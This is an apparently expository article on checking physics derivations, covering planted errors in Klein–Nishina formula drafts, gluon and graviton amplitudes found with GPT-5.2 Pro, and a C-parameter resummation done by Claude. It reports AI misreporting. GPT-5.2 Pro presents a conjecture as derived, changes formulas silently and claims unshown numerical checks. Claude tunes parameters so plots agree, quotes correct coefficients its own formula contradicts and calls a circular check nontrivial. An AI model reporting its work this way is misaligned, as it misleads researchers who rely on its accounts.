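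Checking the low-energy limit with a number instead of an expansion can be misleading. At x = 0.01, the correct B is 1.3073 and the draft's is 1.3170. Thomson's value is 1.3333, so the wrong formula is closer to it. A physicist who accepts anything within 2 or 3 per cent will pass both formulas, and one who prefers the closer match will choose the wrong one. The better test is to calculate the fraction by which each result falls below Thomson's value and divide it by x. The answer should be close to 2. The correct formula gives 1.95 and the draft's gives 1.23.

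The high-energy limit has a similar problem because a logarithm grows slowly. *Compton scattering in particle-in-cell codes* gives only the leading term, without the 1/2. At x = 100, a photon energy of about 51 MeV, the correct B is 8 per cent above that term and the draft's B is 18 per cent above it. Neither looks like a match, and it is hard to tell which discrepancy is acceptable. When the expected value includes the 1/2, the correct formula is within about 1 per cent of it and the draft is still 7 per cent too high.

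A second error in Pain and Croset's preprint follows the same pattern. They average the opacity over the photon energies present in a hot gas. Their last steps should give Thomson's opacity divided by a series that begins 1 + 9.58t, where t is the thermal energy divided by the electron's rest energy, but the final formula multiplies by the series instead. The two versions agree at t = 0, so checking that limit misses the error. Scattering is weaker than Thomson's value at every photon energy above zero, so the average must be lower too. At t = 0.01 the printed formula is 9 per cent above Thomson's value, and the corrected one is 8 per cent below. Checking whether the opacity falls with temperature, as it should, is enough to find the error.

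Klein and Nishina's own surviving notes contain errors of this kind. Yazaki (2017), in *How the Klein–Nishina formula was derived*, found wrong signs, abandoned calculations and a missing factor that arises from a change of variables. This factor depends on how fast the electron recoils and approaches 1 at low photon energy, so checking the Thomson limit would not have revealed that it was missing.

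The last stage of the derivation required adding up many terms, which Klein recalled that he and Nishina did separately to avoid mistakes, until "our independent results agreed". In the manuscript of his own later paper on light that scatters twice, Nishina forgot that the photon reaches the second electron with a lower frequency than it had at the first. That error also disappears at low energy, where the photon keeps its frequency. Christian Møller found it when he checked the calculation at Niels Bohr's suggestion. A short version had already gone to *Nature*, and Nishina had to send a correction.

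### When a correct formula seems to fail

A check can also fail because of how computers do arithmetic. Suppose someone tests the correct formula against Thomson's limit by programming B exactly as written and evaluating it at smaller and smaller values of x. Double precision, the usual number format, keeps about 16 significant digits and gives these results:

| x | Correct B | B in double precision |
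|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.3307 | 1.3307 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.3331 | 1.3331 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.3333 | 1.4243 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.3333 | −56.2 |

At x = 10⁻⁵ the computed value is 7 per cent too high, and at 10⁻⁶ it is negative, which is also the symptom of the flipped sign. Both errors come from cancellation in the second square bracket of B, where two quantities close to 2 differ by only 4x²/3, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at x = 10⁻⁵. To find the logarithm, the program first stores 1 + 2x, and at this x the stored number is too small by 9 × 10⁻¹⁷. The formula divides the resulting error by x inside the bracket and by x² outside it. Together these divisions multiply the error by 10¹⁵, so it becomes 0.09 in B.

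Rounding errors of this sort behave differently from a mistake in the formula as x shrinks. The formula with the flipped sign gives about −0.667 at both x = 10⁻³ and x = 10⁻⁴, because it has a definite limit. Rounding errors vary erratically and grow roughly a thousandfold each time x becomes ten times smaller. Repeating the calculation with 50 digits instead of 16, in software such as Mathematica, also distinguishes the two. The correct formula then gives 1.3333 at x = 10⁻⁶, while the one with the flipped sign still gives −0.667.

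The other remedy is to use the series for small x:

B ≈ (4/3)(1 − 2x + 26x²/5).

At x = 10⁻³ the series and the full formula agree to seven significant figures, so that is a good place to switch between them. *grmonty* (2009), which describes a program that traces light near black holes, notes that the expansion is numerically stable at small x and the full formula is not. Many programming languages have a function, often called log1p, that computes ln(1 + 2x) without first storing 1 + 2x. With it, the full formula gives good values at x = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but by about 10⁻⁸ the two quantities in the bracket are too close for double precision to distinguish. For checking a draft, x = 0.001 is small enough that going lower has no benefit.

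Conventions can cause a false alarm in this example too. *Radiation processes and models* (2018) defines x, for an electron at rest, as twice the photon's energy divided by the electron's rest energy. Inserting x = 1 into that version gives 0.750 instead of 0.574, so a checker may conclude that one of the formulas is 31 per cent off. Inserting x = 2 gives 0.574. The Thomson limit doesn't reveal the mismatch, because doubling x makes no difference when x is zero.

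A comparison with experiment may fail because the formula assumes a free electron. In a real atom the electron is bound, which matters most when the photon gives it little momentum. Nelms estimates that for 300 keV photons deflected by 4 degrees in lead, this kind of scattering is only about half as frequent as the formula predicts.

### The planted errors and the checks

The table lists B = σ/(2πr²) for the correct formula and for each draft, so halving the prefactor halves every value. Where a draft fails, its result is in brackets.

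| Check | Correct formula | Sign of ln(1 + 2x)/(2x) flipped | Prefactor halved | 1 + 2x instead of 1 + 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of σ | area | passes | passes | passes |
| Sign of σ | positive | fails (negative) | passes | passes |
| Limit as x → 0 | 4/3 | fails (−2/3) | fails (2/3) | passes |
| Next term at small x | −8x/3 | fails (−2x/3) | fails (−4x/3) | fails (−5x/3) |
| Leading term at large x | ln(2x)/(2x) | fails (−ln(2x)/(2x)) | fails (ln(2x)/(4x)) | passes |
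| Next term at large x | 1/(4x) | passes | fails (1/(8x)) | fails (1/(2x)) |
| Value at x = 1 divided by value at x → 0 | 0.431 | fails (0.786) | passes | fails (0.514) |
| Value at x = 1 | 0.574 | fails (−0.524) | fails (0.287) | fails (0.685) |

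## Checks on the gluon and graviton formulas found with GPT-5.2

A draft of the Klein–Nishina formula is easy to test because Thomson's result and decades of later work give known answers to compare it with. A new scattering amplitude has no such reference values, so anyone checking it has to rely on rules that all amplitudes of its kind obey. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) derives a formula for gluon amplitudes that physicists had often presumed to be zero. The paper gives explicit results for three to six gluons but doesn't state who computed them. An internal OpenAI model proved GPT-5.2 Pro's general formula, which covers any number of gluons, and the authors also checked it by hand.

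### Why physicists expected zero

A gluon has plus helicity if its spin points along its direction of motion, and minus helicity if its spin points the opposite way. In a single-minus amplitude, one of the n gluons has minus helicity and the other n − 1 have plus. The argument that these amplitudes vanish relies on counting and applies at tree level, the lowest order of approximation.

Each term in the amplitude contains n polarisation vectors, one per gluon, and each vector must multiply either another polarisation vector or a momentum. As with photons, the physicist can choose part of each polarisation vector. One choice makes the product of any two of the vectors zero, so a term can be nonzero only if every vector multiplies a momentum. But the points where gluons interact supply at most n − 2 momenta, too few for n vectors, so every term is zero.

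The argument fails when the convenient choice would require dividing by zero. The momentum of a massless particle is a product of two smaller objects, λ and λ̃, each with two components. With this choice, the polarisation vector of each plus-helicity gluon has a denominator that vanishes if the gluon's λ is parallel to the λ of the minus-helicity gluon. When all the λs are parallel, the choice isn't available and the argument doesn't apply. Guevara and colleagues call this arrangement half-collinear, because the λs are parallel but the λ̃s can still differ.

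In ordinary spacetime, λ determines the direction of λ̃, so particles with parallel λs also have parallel λ̃s. Half-collinear momenta whose λ̃s point in different directions exist only if the momenta are complex, or in Klein space, a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. No collider can produce such momenta, so the formulas can't be compared directly with experiment.

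### The rules for gluon amplitudes

Once the λs are parallel, the amplitude depends only on the λ̃s, which we can draw as arrows in a plane. Momentum conservation means that the arrows add up to zero. For particles 1 and 2 with arrows (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), define the bracket

b₁₂ = y₁x₂ − x₁y₂,

and let sg₁₂ be its sign, +1 or −1. Swapping the labels reverses the sign, so sg₂₁ = −sg₁₂.

Gluons carry a charge called colour. Physicists split the full amplitude into pieces, one for each order in which the gluons can sit around a circle, and A₁₂₃₄ is the piece for the order 1, 2, 3, 4. After removing factors common to all the pieces, Guevara and colleagues find

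A₁₂₃ = sg₁₂ and

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃sg₄₁ + sg₁₂sg₃₄).

They list five properties that such amplitudes must have:

- Cyclicity: A₁₂₃₄ must equal A₂₃₄₁, because an order around a circle has no starting point.
- Reflection: reversing the order must multiply the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ.
- U(1) decoupling: a gluon without colour would behave like a photon and could not interact with the others. If you insert one gluon at every possible place in the order of the rest, the amplitudes must therefore add up to zero.
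- Kleiss–Kuijf relations: these are more general sums of the same kind. They reduce the number of independent orders from (n − 1)! to (n − 2)!.
- The soft theorem: as the energy of gluon n goes to zero, the amplitude must approach ½(sgₙ₋₁,ₙ + sgₙ,₁) times the amplitude for the other n − 1 gluons.

These checks overlap. For four gluons, the Kleiss–Kuijf relations give no constraints beyond reflection and decoupling. The paper's five-gluon example, A₁₂₃₄₅ + A₁₂₃₅₄ + A₁₂₄₃₅ + A₁₄₂₃₅ = 0, is also a decoupling identity, because it sums over the positions of gluon 4 in the order 1, 2, 3, 5.

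The Berends–Giele recursion, a different sort of test, builds the amplitude for n gluons from pieces with fewer gluons. It is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, which is the standard but laborious way to calculate an amplitude.

### The four-gluon amplitude in full

To test cyclicity, move every label in A₁₂₃₄ one place along, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 1:

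A₂₃₄₁ = ½(sg₃₄sg₁₂ + sg₂₃sg₄₁).

The two terms have changed places, and their sum is the same. Reversing the order gives

A₄₃₂₁ = ½(sg₃₂sg₁₄ + sg₄₃sg₂₁).

Every sign has flipped, but each term contains two signs, so the amplitude is unchanged, as it should be for an even number of gluons.

For decoupling, insert gluon 1 at each of the three places in the order 2, 3, 4. The amplitudes are

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃sg₄₁ + sg₁₂sg₃₄),

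A₁₃₄₂ = ½(sg₃₄sg₂₁ + sg₁₃sg₄₂) and

A₁₄₂₃ = ½(sg₄₂sg₃₁ + sg₁₄sg₂₃).

The six terms cancel in pairs. For example, sg₁₂sg₃₄ in the first line cancels sg₃₄sg₂₁ in the second.

A numerical example helps catch mistakes in this kind of algebra. The arrows (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 5) and (−3, −6) add up to zero. Their brackets are b₁₂ = −1, b₁₃ = −5, b₁₄ = 6, b₂₃ = −4, b₂₄ = 3 and b₃₄ = −9. The three amplitudes are then 1, 0 and −1, which do add up to zero.

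For the soft theorem, let arrow 4 shrink to nothing without turning. The signs sg₃₄ and sg₄₁ keep their values, because they depend only on the arrow's direction. The other three arrows must now add up to zero by themselves, so arrow 3 is minus the sum of arrows 1 and 2. The bracket of an arrow with itself is zero, which leaves b₂₃ = −b₂₁ = b₁₂. Hence sg₂₃ = sg₁₂, and

A₁₂₃₄ → ½(sg₁₂sg₄₁ + sg₁₂sg₃₄) = ½(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)A₁₂₃.

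This is exactly what the soft theorem requires.

### Two wrong versions

Suppose a draft had a minus sign between the two terms:

½(sg₂₃sg₄₁ − sg₁₂sg₃₄).

Shifting the labels cyclically now reverses the sign of the whole expression, so the draft fails the cyclicity check. It still passes the reflection check because each term still contains two signs.

A numerical test of cyclicity could miss the error. With the arrows above, the draft gives zero for the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and zero is unaffected by a change of sign. The order 1, 3, 4, 2 reveals the problem, because the draft gives −1 before the labels move and +1 afterwards. Decoupling is the safer numerical test here. The draft's three amplitudes add up to

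sg₂₃sg₄₁ − sg₁₂sg₃₄ − sg₁₃sg₄₂.

Each of these terms is +1 or −1, and three such numbers cannot add up to zero, so the draft fails for every choice of arrows.

Now suppose that the sign is right but the draft is missing the factor of ½. Cyclicity, reflection, decoupling and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations all compare four-gluon amplitudes with one another, so a common factor cancels and the draft passes all four checks. Of the listed checks, only the soft theorem compares a four-gluon amplitude with a three-gluon one. If sg₃₄ and sg₄₁ are equal, the draft's soft limit is twice the required value. If they are opposite, both sides are zero and the check doesn't detect the error.

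Even checking a draft against the soft theorem won't reveal an extra factor that is the same for every number of gluons, including three, because the factor appears on both sides of the theorem and cancels. To detect it, a physicist has to calculate the absolute size of at least one amplitude.

The recursion does that. For four gluons most of its terms are zero, and momentum conservation simplifies the rest to

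A₁₂₃₄ = sg₂₃sg₃₄{Θ(r)Θ(s) − Θ(−r)Θ(−s)}, with r = b₁₂/b₂₃ and s = b₄₁/b₃₄.

Here Θ equals 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. The expression in braces is 1 if r and s are both positive, −1 if both are negative and 0 otherwise, which is half the sum of their signs. Since the sign of r is sg₁₂sg₂₃ and the sign of s is sg₄₁sg₃₄,

A₁₂₃₄ = ½sg₂₃sg₃₄(sg₁₂sg₂₃ + sg₄₁sg₃₄).

Any sign multiplied by itself is 1, so this is the published formula, including the ½.

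### From six gluons to any number

The general formulas grow quickly, from two terms for four gluons to eight for five and 32 for six. Guevara and colleagues found a much simpler form for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others. In terms of arrows, this means that a straight line through the origin can separate arrow 1 from the rest. The formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured for this region is a product of n − 2 factors,

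½(sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ + sg₁,₂…ₘ), with m running from 2 to n − 1,

where sg₁,₂…ₘ is the sign of the bracket between arrow 1 and the sum of arrows 2 to m. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the product.

The conjecture extended a pattern in the results for three to six gluons, so those results can't independently check it. A seven-gluon calculation could, but the paper provides a stronger check by proving the formula from the recursion. Half of the recursion's step-function terms vanish in the decay region. The recursion then reduces to a single term, and rewriting that term with signs gives the product formula.

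The four-gluon case shows why terms vanish in the decay region. The term Θ(−r)Θ(−s) contributes only if r and s are both negative. In the decay region, the slope of arrow 1 is a weighted average of the slopes of arrows 2, 3 and 4. If r is negative, slope 2 lies between slopes 1 and 3, and if s is negative, slope 4 also lies between them. Slopes 2, 3 and 4 would then all be on the same side of slope 1, which is impossible because slope 1 is their average.

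The soft theorem is easy to check for the last gluon. Momentum conservation turns sg₁,₂…ₙ₋₁ into sgₙ,₁, so the last factor in the product is the soft factor, and the remaining factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons. The authors report that the theorem also holds for every other gluon except gluon 1, but this is harder to show.

Cyclicity doesn't test the product formula. Gluon 1 has a special role in the formula, and the authors use cyclicity to define the answer in regions where another gluon has that role, so the result is cyclic by construction. The remaining conditions do restrict the formula, and the authors found that it satisfies them.

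Applying the formula outside its region can make it look wrong. With the numerical arrows above, the one that stands apart is arrow 4. For the order 1, 4, 2, 3, the general four-gluon formula gives −1. Using the product formula with gluon 1 in the special role gives

½(sg₁₄ + sg₄₂) × ½(sg₂₃ + sg₃₁) = 0.

The same order read from gluon 4 is 4, 2, 3, 1, and the product is then

½(sg₄₂ + sg₂₃) × ½(sg₃₁ + sg₁₄) = −1,

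which is correct.

### A graviton formula built to pass its tests

In March 2026 the same team extended the result to gravity in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026). They credit GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model with a significant role at all stages. OpenAI (2026) published a transcript of their long conversation with GPT-5.2 Pro, which shows how one formula replaced another.

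The researchers first gave the model the gluon paper to study. They then asked for the gravity version and supplied a recursion to replace the gluon one, along with two consistency conditions. Gravitons have no colour and therefore no order, so relabelling them in any way must leave the amplitude M unchanged. When graviton 1 goes soft, the prompt required

M₁₂…ₙ → (|b₁₂| + |b₁₃| + … + |b₁ₙ|)M₂…ₙ.

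After thinking for 19 minutes, the model proposed a sum over trees, where a tree is a set of links that joins all n gravitons without forming a loop. The formula multiplies the sizes |b| of the brackets for all the links in a tree, then adds these products over every possible tree. The model described this as a "right-looking" target that still needed a full proof.

The graviton formula passes both tests in the prompt, symmetry and the soft theorem. It is symmetric under relabeling the gravitons because it sums over every tree, which treats all the labels alike. If graviton 1 is soft, all its brackets are small, so the largest terms come from trees in which it has only one link. That link contributes |b₁₂|, |b₁₃| or another bracket of graviton 1, and the rest of the tree joins the remaining gravitons. Adding these terms reproduces the soft theorem.

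The model had chosen the tree sum because it was the simplest symmetric expression that gains one bracket with each added particle. The model's heading for its soft-theorem check included the words "works essentially automatically". Passing the two tests was therefore weak evidence that the formula was right.

In the next reply the tree sum was no longer a target. The model presented it as the outcome of a calculation, although the argument for the crucial step was only an analogy with the gluon paper. It also wrote out the smallest cases, including

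M₁₂₃ = |b₁₂||b₁₃| + |b₁₂||b₂₃| + |b₁₃||b₂₃|.

The three-particle case is enough to reject the model's formula. With three particles, momentum conservation makes all three brackets the same size, b, so the tree sum gives 3b². The symmetries of special relativity fix the form of any three-particle amplitude, and here the correct answer is b. A tree on n particles has n − 1 links, so every term in the formula has one bracket too many.

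### What the recursion changed

In their next message, the researchers asked the model to work out the general half-collinear amplitude before returning to the decay region. They didn't mention the three-graviton case. The model wrote down a recursion over all n particles, and its three-graviton amplitude still had two brackets in each term.

The researchers then asked the model to verify the LSZ reduction explicitly. This is the standard procedure for turning the result of the recursion, which leaves one particle off-shell, into an amplitude. After carrying it out and calculating examples, the model changed the formula. The trees now joined only the n − 1 particles other than the minus-helicity graviton, and the three-graviton amplitude became |b₁₂|. The reply did not mention that this contradicted the earlier formulas.

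For four gravitons, the calculation gives a sum over the three trees that join particles 1, 2 and 3. Depending on the signs of certain brackets, each tree counts with a factor of 1, 0 or −1. The graviton paper simplifies the result to

M₁₂₃₄ = ½(|b₁₂||b₃₄| + |b₁₃||b₂₄| + |b₁₄||b₂₃|).

Permutation symmetry is a real test of this formula because the recursion, which treats particle 4 differently from the others, does not guarantee a symmetric answer. The answer is nonetheless symmetric in all four labels.

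The soft theorem is also informative now. As graviton 4 goes soft, b₁₂, b₁₃ and b₂₃ become equal in size, and

M₁₂₃₄ → ½(|b₁₄| + |b₂₄| + |b₃₄|)M₁₂₃.

The prompt stated the soft theorem without a factor of ½, so this time the expected answer needed correcting, at least with the paper's normalisation. The researchers later told the model to include the factor, and the published theorem has it.

The model itself detected the ½, but its suggested fix, multiplying all the amplitudes by 2, doesn't work. The soft theorem has an amplitude on each side, so doubling both leaves the ½ in place. Removing it requires a factor that doubles with every additional graviton, such as 2ⁿ⁻³.

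With that rescaling, the correct amplitude also passes both tests in the prompt, so they can't distinguish it from the tree sum, even though the two formulas give very different numbers. The table uses the four arrows from the gluon example, and b is again the common size of the brackets when there are three gravitons.

| Formula | M₁₂₃ | M₁₂₃₄ | Permutation symmetry | Soft theorem in the prompt | Recursion |
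|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first tree sum | 3b² | 1278 | passes | passes | fails |
| Published amplitude | b | 24 | passes | fails by a factor of 2 | passes |
| Published amplitude times 2ⁿ⁻³ | b | 48 | passes | passes | fails by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻³ |

The last row could describe the same physics with a different convention for the strength of gravity, but the first row could not because it has the wrong number of brackets. Doubling the length of every arrow makes each bracket four times as large, so the correct four-graviton amplitude grows by a factor of 16, while the tree sum grows by a factor of 64.

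The model also reported checking the soft theorem for five gravitons, but this check is much harder to assess than the one for four, where it wrote out the limit line by line. For five, it described which terms mattered, wrote "Carrying that bookkeeping through" and stated the result. It also claimed to have confirmed the result numerically but gave no numbers.

### From a sum over trees to a product

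In the decay region, where one graviton turns into all the others, the model next obtained a sum over trees on the n − 1 outgoing particles. A tree counts only if every link satisfies a condition on the signs of the brackets. The model then corrected its earlier claim, calling the plain tree sum a "natural guess". It said the plain sum would be right only in a special part of the region, where every tree satisfies the link conditions.

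That correction was incomplete. It didn't mention the extra bracket in the original formula, and the special part of the region does not exist for four or more gravitons. For every tree to count, the slope of the incoming particle's arrow would have to lie between the slopes of every pair of outgoing arrows, but one number can't lie between every pair of three or more others. In the numerical example, the plain sum over trees joining the three outgoing gravitons is

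(1 × 4) + (5 × 4) + (1 × 5) = 29.

The last of these trees, which links graviton 1 to both 2 and 3, fails its condition. Leaving it out gives the correct value of 24.

The researchers asked the model to simplify the sum with the matrix-tree theorem, which converts some sums over trees into a determinant. The model replied that the theorem did not apply, because it requires each link to have a fixed weight, and here a link may count in one tree but not in another. The graviton paper gives the same warning in a footnote.

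The researchers then asked whether extra assumptions would help, and suggested putting the slopes in a particular order. The model found a simplification when exactly one outgoing slope is above the incoming particle's slope. If the outgoing gravitons are numbered in order of increasing slope, a tree counts only if the labels increase along every path towards graviton n − 1. The theorem does apply to these trees, and the determinant factorises into a product. For four and five gravitons it gives

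M₁₂₃₄ = (|b₁₂| + |b₁₃|)|b₂₃| and

M₁₂₃₄₅ = (|b₁₂| + |b₁₃| + |b₁₄|)(|b₂₃| + |b₂₄|)|b₃₄|.

The product has n − 2 factors, as in the abstract of the published paper, and each term in a factor has one bracket. The four arrows above satisfy the condition on the slopes, and the product is (1 + 5) × 4 = 24, which agrees with the general formula. For five gravitons, the three factors replace an expression with 44 terms.

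The soft theorem for graviton 1 follows from the first factor. The brackets of arrow 1 with the other arrows add up to zero, and in this region only the bracket with the incoming particle has the opposite sign from the rest. The first factor is therefore half the sum of the brackets' absolute values. In the example this is ½(1 + 5 + 6) = 6. The original prompt was missing this ½.

Guevara and colleagues also derive the product a second way. They start from the three-graviton amplitude and add gravitons one at a time, using a symmetry of gravity called Lw₁₊∞. This derivation assumes that the symmetry applies to single-minus amplitudes and that the amplitude varies smoothly within the region. The derivation from the recursion doesn't need these assumptions, so the agreement between the two derivations supports them.

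### A mistake that the convenient choice hid

Near the end of the conversation, the researchers asked the model to write a complete paper and allowed it to mark uncertain steps in red. Its draft had an error in the factor that multiplies M to give the full amplitude. The gluon paper has a similar factor, containing ⟨r1⟩, ⟨r2⟩ and so on, which compare each particle's λ with a reference vector r. The model had said earlier that the gravity factor was the square of the gluon one. For the minus-helicity graviton, the draft has ⟨rn⟩ to the power 2(n + 1), but the published paper has ⟨rn⟩ to the power n + 3.

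A scaling test shows that the published power is right and the draft's is wrong. Multiplying a particle's λ by t and dividing its λ̃ by t leaves its momentum unchanged. If the particle is a minus-helicity graviton, this must multiply the amplitude by t⁴. The full amplitude also contains n − 1 delta functions, which restrict it to half-collinear momenta, and each contributes a factor of 1/t. The published power gives n + 3 − (n − 1) = 4, as required. The draft's power gives 2(n + 1) − (n − 1) = n + 3, which is 7 instead of 4 for four gravitons.

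The calculations of M could not have exposed this error because, for convenience, r and the scale of each λ are chosen so that every ⟨ri⟩ equals 1. Any power of 1 is 1, so the draft and the published formula agree for this choice, and the factor has to be tested with a different one.

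## Checks on a collider calculation carried out by Claude

Unlike the gluon and graviton formulas, the answer from Matthew Schwartz's project could be compared with an earlier calculation and a simulation. Over the last two weeks of December 2025, he and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on collision debris close to a point where the usual approximation breaks down. He was confident he could solve the problem himself. Claude did all the calculations, ran the simulations and wrote the manuscript for the resulting paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026).

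Schwartz's rule was to use only text prompts. He could not edit Claude's files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by GPT-5.2 or Gemini if it also came only from text prompts. The leading models all failed when he asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, so he had Claude follow a plan of 102 tasks and write a summary of each one.

### The C-parameter and its shoulder

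The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how the particles from a collision spread out. For particles of negligible mass with total energy Q, it is

C = (3/Q²) × the sum of EᵢEⱼ sin²θᵢⱼ over all pairs,

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the energies of the two particles in a pair and θᵢⱼ is the angle between them. Two particles flying apart back to back give C = 0, and an even spread in all directions gives C = 1. Three particles give at most 3/4, which they reach when they have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees. Each of the three pairs then contributes 1/9 × 3/4 to the sum.

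Physicists also write C in terms of three numbers, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which measure how the momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions. The numbers are never negative and add up to 1, and

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁).

If every particle lies in one plane, one of these numbers is zero and C is 3λ₁(1 − λ₁), which can't exceed 3/4. So C can exceed 3/4 only if the particles don't all lie in one plane, which requires at least four particles.

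The lowest-order calculation has only three particles, so its prediction drops from a finite height to zero at C = 3/4. The next order allows a fourth particle, but just above 3/4 its prediction grows without limit. If c stands for (8/3)(C − 3/4) and a for the strength of the strong force divided by 2π, the growing part is

a²A(D ln²c + G ln c).

Here aA, with A ≈ 7.64, is the height just below 3/4. The constants D = 2C_F + C_A = 17/3 and G = 3C_F + β₀/2 = 47/6 depend on how strongly quarks and gluons couple to the strong force. Anthropic's *Task 1.2*, Claude's summary of the earlier literature, credits Catani and Webber (1997) with the first analysis of such divergences, known as Sudakov shoulders. Resummation removes the divergence by adding up the largest logarithms from every order.

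### Scale independence

To resum the logarithms, physicists split the process into three factors. The hard factor H describes the production of three high-energy particles. The jet factor J describes particles that fly almost parallel to one of those three, and the soft factor S describes low-energy radiation. A factorization formula combines the factors, and a mathematical transform turns the combination into the product HJS.

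Each factor depends on the renormalization scale μ, but the product must not. Renormalization-group invariance is the requirement that

d ln H/d ln μ + d ln J/d ln μ + d ln S/d ln μ = 0.

Each derivative has a part that contains a logarithm and a part that doesn't. Apart from a common factor, the logarithms from H, J and S add up to

ln(Q²/μ²) − 2 ln(Q²c/μ²) + ln(Q²c²/μ²),

which is zero for every c and μ. For the parts without logarithms, the condition in the January paper is γ_H = γ_J + γ_S, with

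γ_H = −2G − 2D ln 3, γ_J = −2G − 4D ln 3 and γ_S = 2D ln 3.

The ln 3 terms come from the 120-degree geometry. The equality is a real test if the three values are calculated separately, because an error in any one of them breaks it. The test does not detect a wrong constant multiplying a whole factor, since a constant does not depend on μ.

### Expansion to fixed order

A resummed formula contains terms of every order in a. If we expand it in powers of a, the first few terms must agree with coefficients that someone has calculated directly. A simplified version of the C-parameter result shows how this works. Keeping only the largest logarithms and treating a as constant, the prediction just above the shoulder is

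aA(1 − R), with R = exp(−aD ln²c).

The exponential expands to 1 − aD ln²c + a²D² ln⁴c/2 − …, so the prediction becomes

a²AD ln²c − …,

which agrees with the known double-logarithm term. At c = 0.01, with the strong coupling at 0.118, that first term alone is 2.26 times the height just below the shoulder. The full exponential gives 0.90 times the height. As c goes to zero, the first term goes to infinity, but the resummed result approaches the height itself and joins up with the distribution below 3/4.

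The expansion tests only the orders someone has calculated. If R were 1/(1 + aD ln²c), the first term would be the same, but the prediction at c = 0.01 would be 0.69 times the height instead of 0.90 times.

A related check varies the scales of the hard, jet and soft factors. Resummation comes from evaluating each factor at a different scale, so the resummed result should reduce to the fixed-order one when all three scales are equal. The January paper sets the jet scale to Qcᵗᐟ² and the soft scale to Qcᵗ, then lowers t from 1 towards 0, which brings the three scales together. The curve for t = 0.01 closely follows the fixed-order prediction.

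### Comparison with EVENT2

EVENT2 is an old Fortran program that simulates electron–positron collisions at fixed order, so it computes the a² coefficient numerically without using the factorization formula. Claude compiled and ran it without difficulty but struggled with normalisation, including simple factors of 2 and sorting events into histogram bins.

The test subtracts the predicted logarithms, A(D ln²c + G ln c), from the simulated coefficient. If D and G are right, the remainder must approach a finite value as c goes to zero. The January paper does this separately for each of the three combinations of colour factors, so an error in one can't cancel an error in another. The total remainder tends to 144 ± 3. Since this number comes from a fit to the simulation, the comparison tests the logarithms but not the constant terms.

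### A jet factor from the wrong problem

By 22 December Claude had produced a draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz has posted it as *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025). When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for errors. Most of the mistakes were minor, but there was a serious one in the factorization formula, which Claude had copied from another physical system.

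Schwartz does not name the other system, but it was probably the one in an earlier paper he co-wrote. According to Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, another of Claude's summaries, Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang had resummed similar shoulders for thrust and heavy jet mass, two other measures of a collision's shape. In the December draft, Claude says that the jet factors are identical to those in that analysis and that only the soft factor needs a new calculation.

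In the draft, a jet with mass m raises C by (8/3)m²/Q² no matter which direction its particles separate in. The planar case shows that this is wrong. If the jet splits into two particles within the plane of the other jets, all the particles lie in one plane and C can't exceed 3/4, but the draft's formula gives a larger value.

The correct formula follows from the definition of C. Close to the symmetric arrangement, momentum out of the plane raises C by

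(3/2Q) × the sum of p²/E,

where p is a particle's momentum perpendicular to the plane and E is its energy. For a jet that splits at an angle φ to the plane, this gives (9/2)(m²/Q²) sin²φ, as in the January paper. It is zero for a split within the plane. Even averaged over all angles, the draft's value is 19 per cent too high.

Schwartz spent hours confirming that the jet factor was the problem, but he doesn't say which check exposed it. One of his prompts suggests that he found at least part of it by reading the derivation. In it, he tells Claude that it has used a formula for three particles and must start from the one for any number. The equation numbers he gives match the December draft. The draft's general formula is also wrong. It has 3/2 in front of the sum instead of 3, so for three equal particles at 120 degrees it gives C = 3/8 instead of 3/4.

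An honest fixed-order expansion would also have exposed the jet factor. In terms of c, a splitting jet contributes 12 sin²φ m²/Q², and the average of ln(12 sin²φ) over all angles is ln 3. The draft's version has 64/9 in place of 12 sin²φ. Combined with a correct soft factor, it changes the coefficient of ln c from G, or 7.8, to

G + 2D ln(64/27) ≈ 17.6.

Yet the draft quotes the correct coefficients and reports that they agree with EVENT2. Those coefficients were already in Catani and Webber's 1997 paper, which Claude had reviewed at the start of the project. The coefficients' agreement with the simulation was good evidence for that paper's result but not for Claude's jet factor.

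Schwartz told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet factor from first principles. Claude then derived the factor correctly. It had not found the error by itself because it kept concluding that the existing formula was right.

### A consistency condition that tested nothing

The December draft also contains a false confirmation that Schwartz doesn't describe. Claude used the condition that the μ-dependence must cancel to predict the constant part of the soft factor. With the draft's sign convention,

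γ_S = −γ_H − γ_J = 2G + 2G = 4G = 94/3.

Claude then reported a direct calculation that gave the same value and called the agreement a nontrivial check.

The claimed γ_S can't be right, because it depends on the number of quark types. At this order the soft factor describes a single gluon radiated by the three jets, and its strength is proportional to D, as the draft states. G also contains β₀, which changes with the number of quark types, so going from five types to four would change the claimed γ_S by 4/3, when it should have no effect. In the January paper the −2G terms are on opposite sides of the condition and cancel, but in the draft they added up, and the soft factor had to cancel the total.

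The draft's proof that the logarithms cancel fails as well. Claude wrote

ln(μ²/Q²) − ln(μ²/Q²c) − ln(μ²/Q²c²) = 0.

At c = 1 the three logarithms are equal, so the left-hand side is −ln(μ²/Q²), which is zero only if μ equals Q. In the correct version, the middle logarithm is counted twice and the last one is added. Elsewhere, Claude works out the largest C for three particles as 2/9 × 3 = 3/4. The product is 2/3, but Claude left out a denominator and still wrote the known answer at the end of the line.

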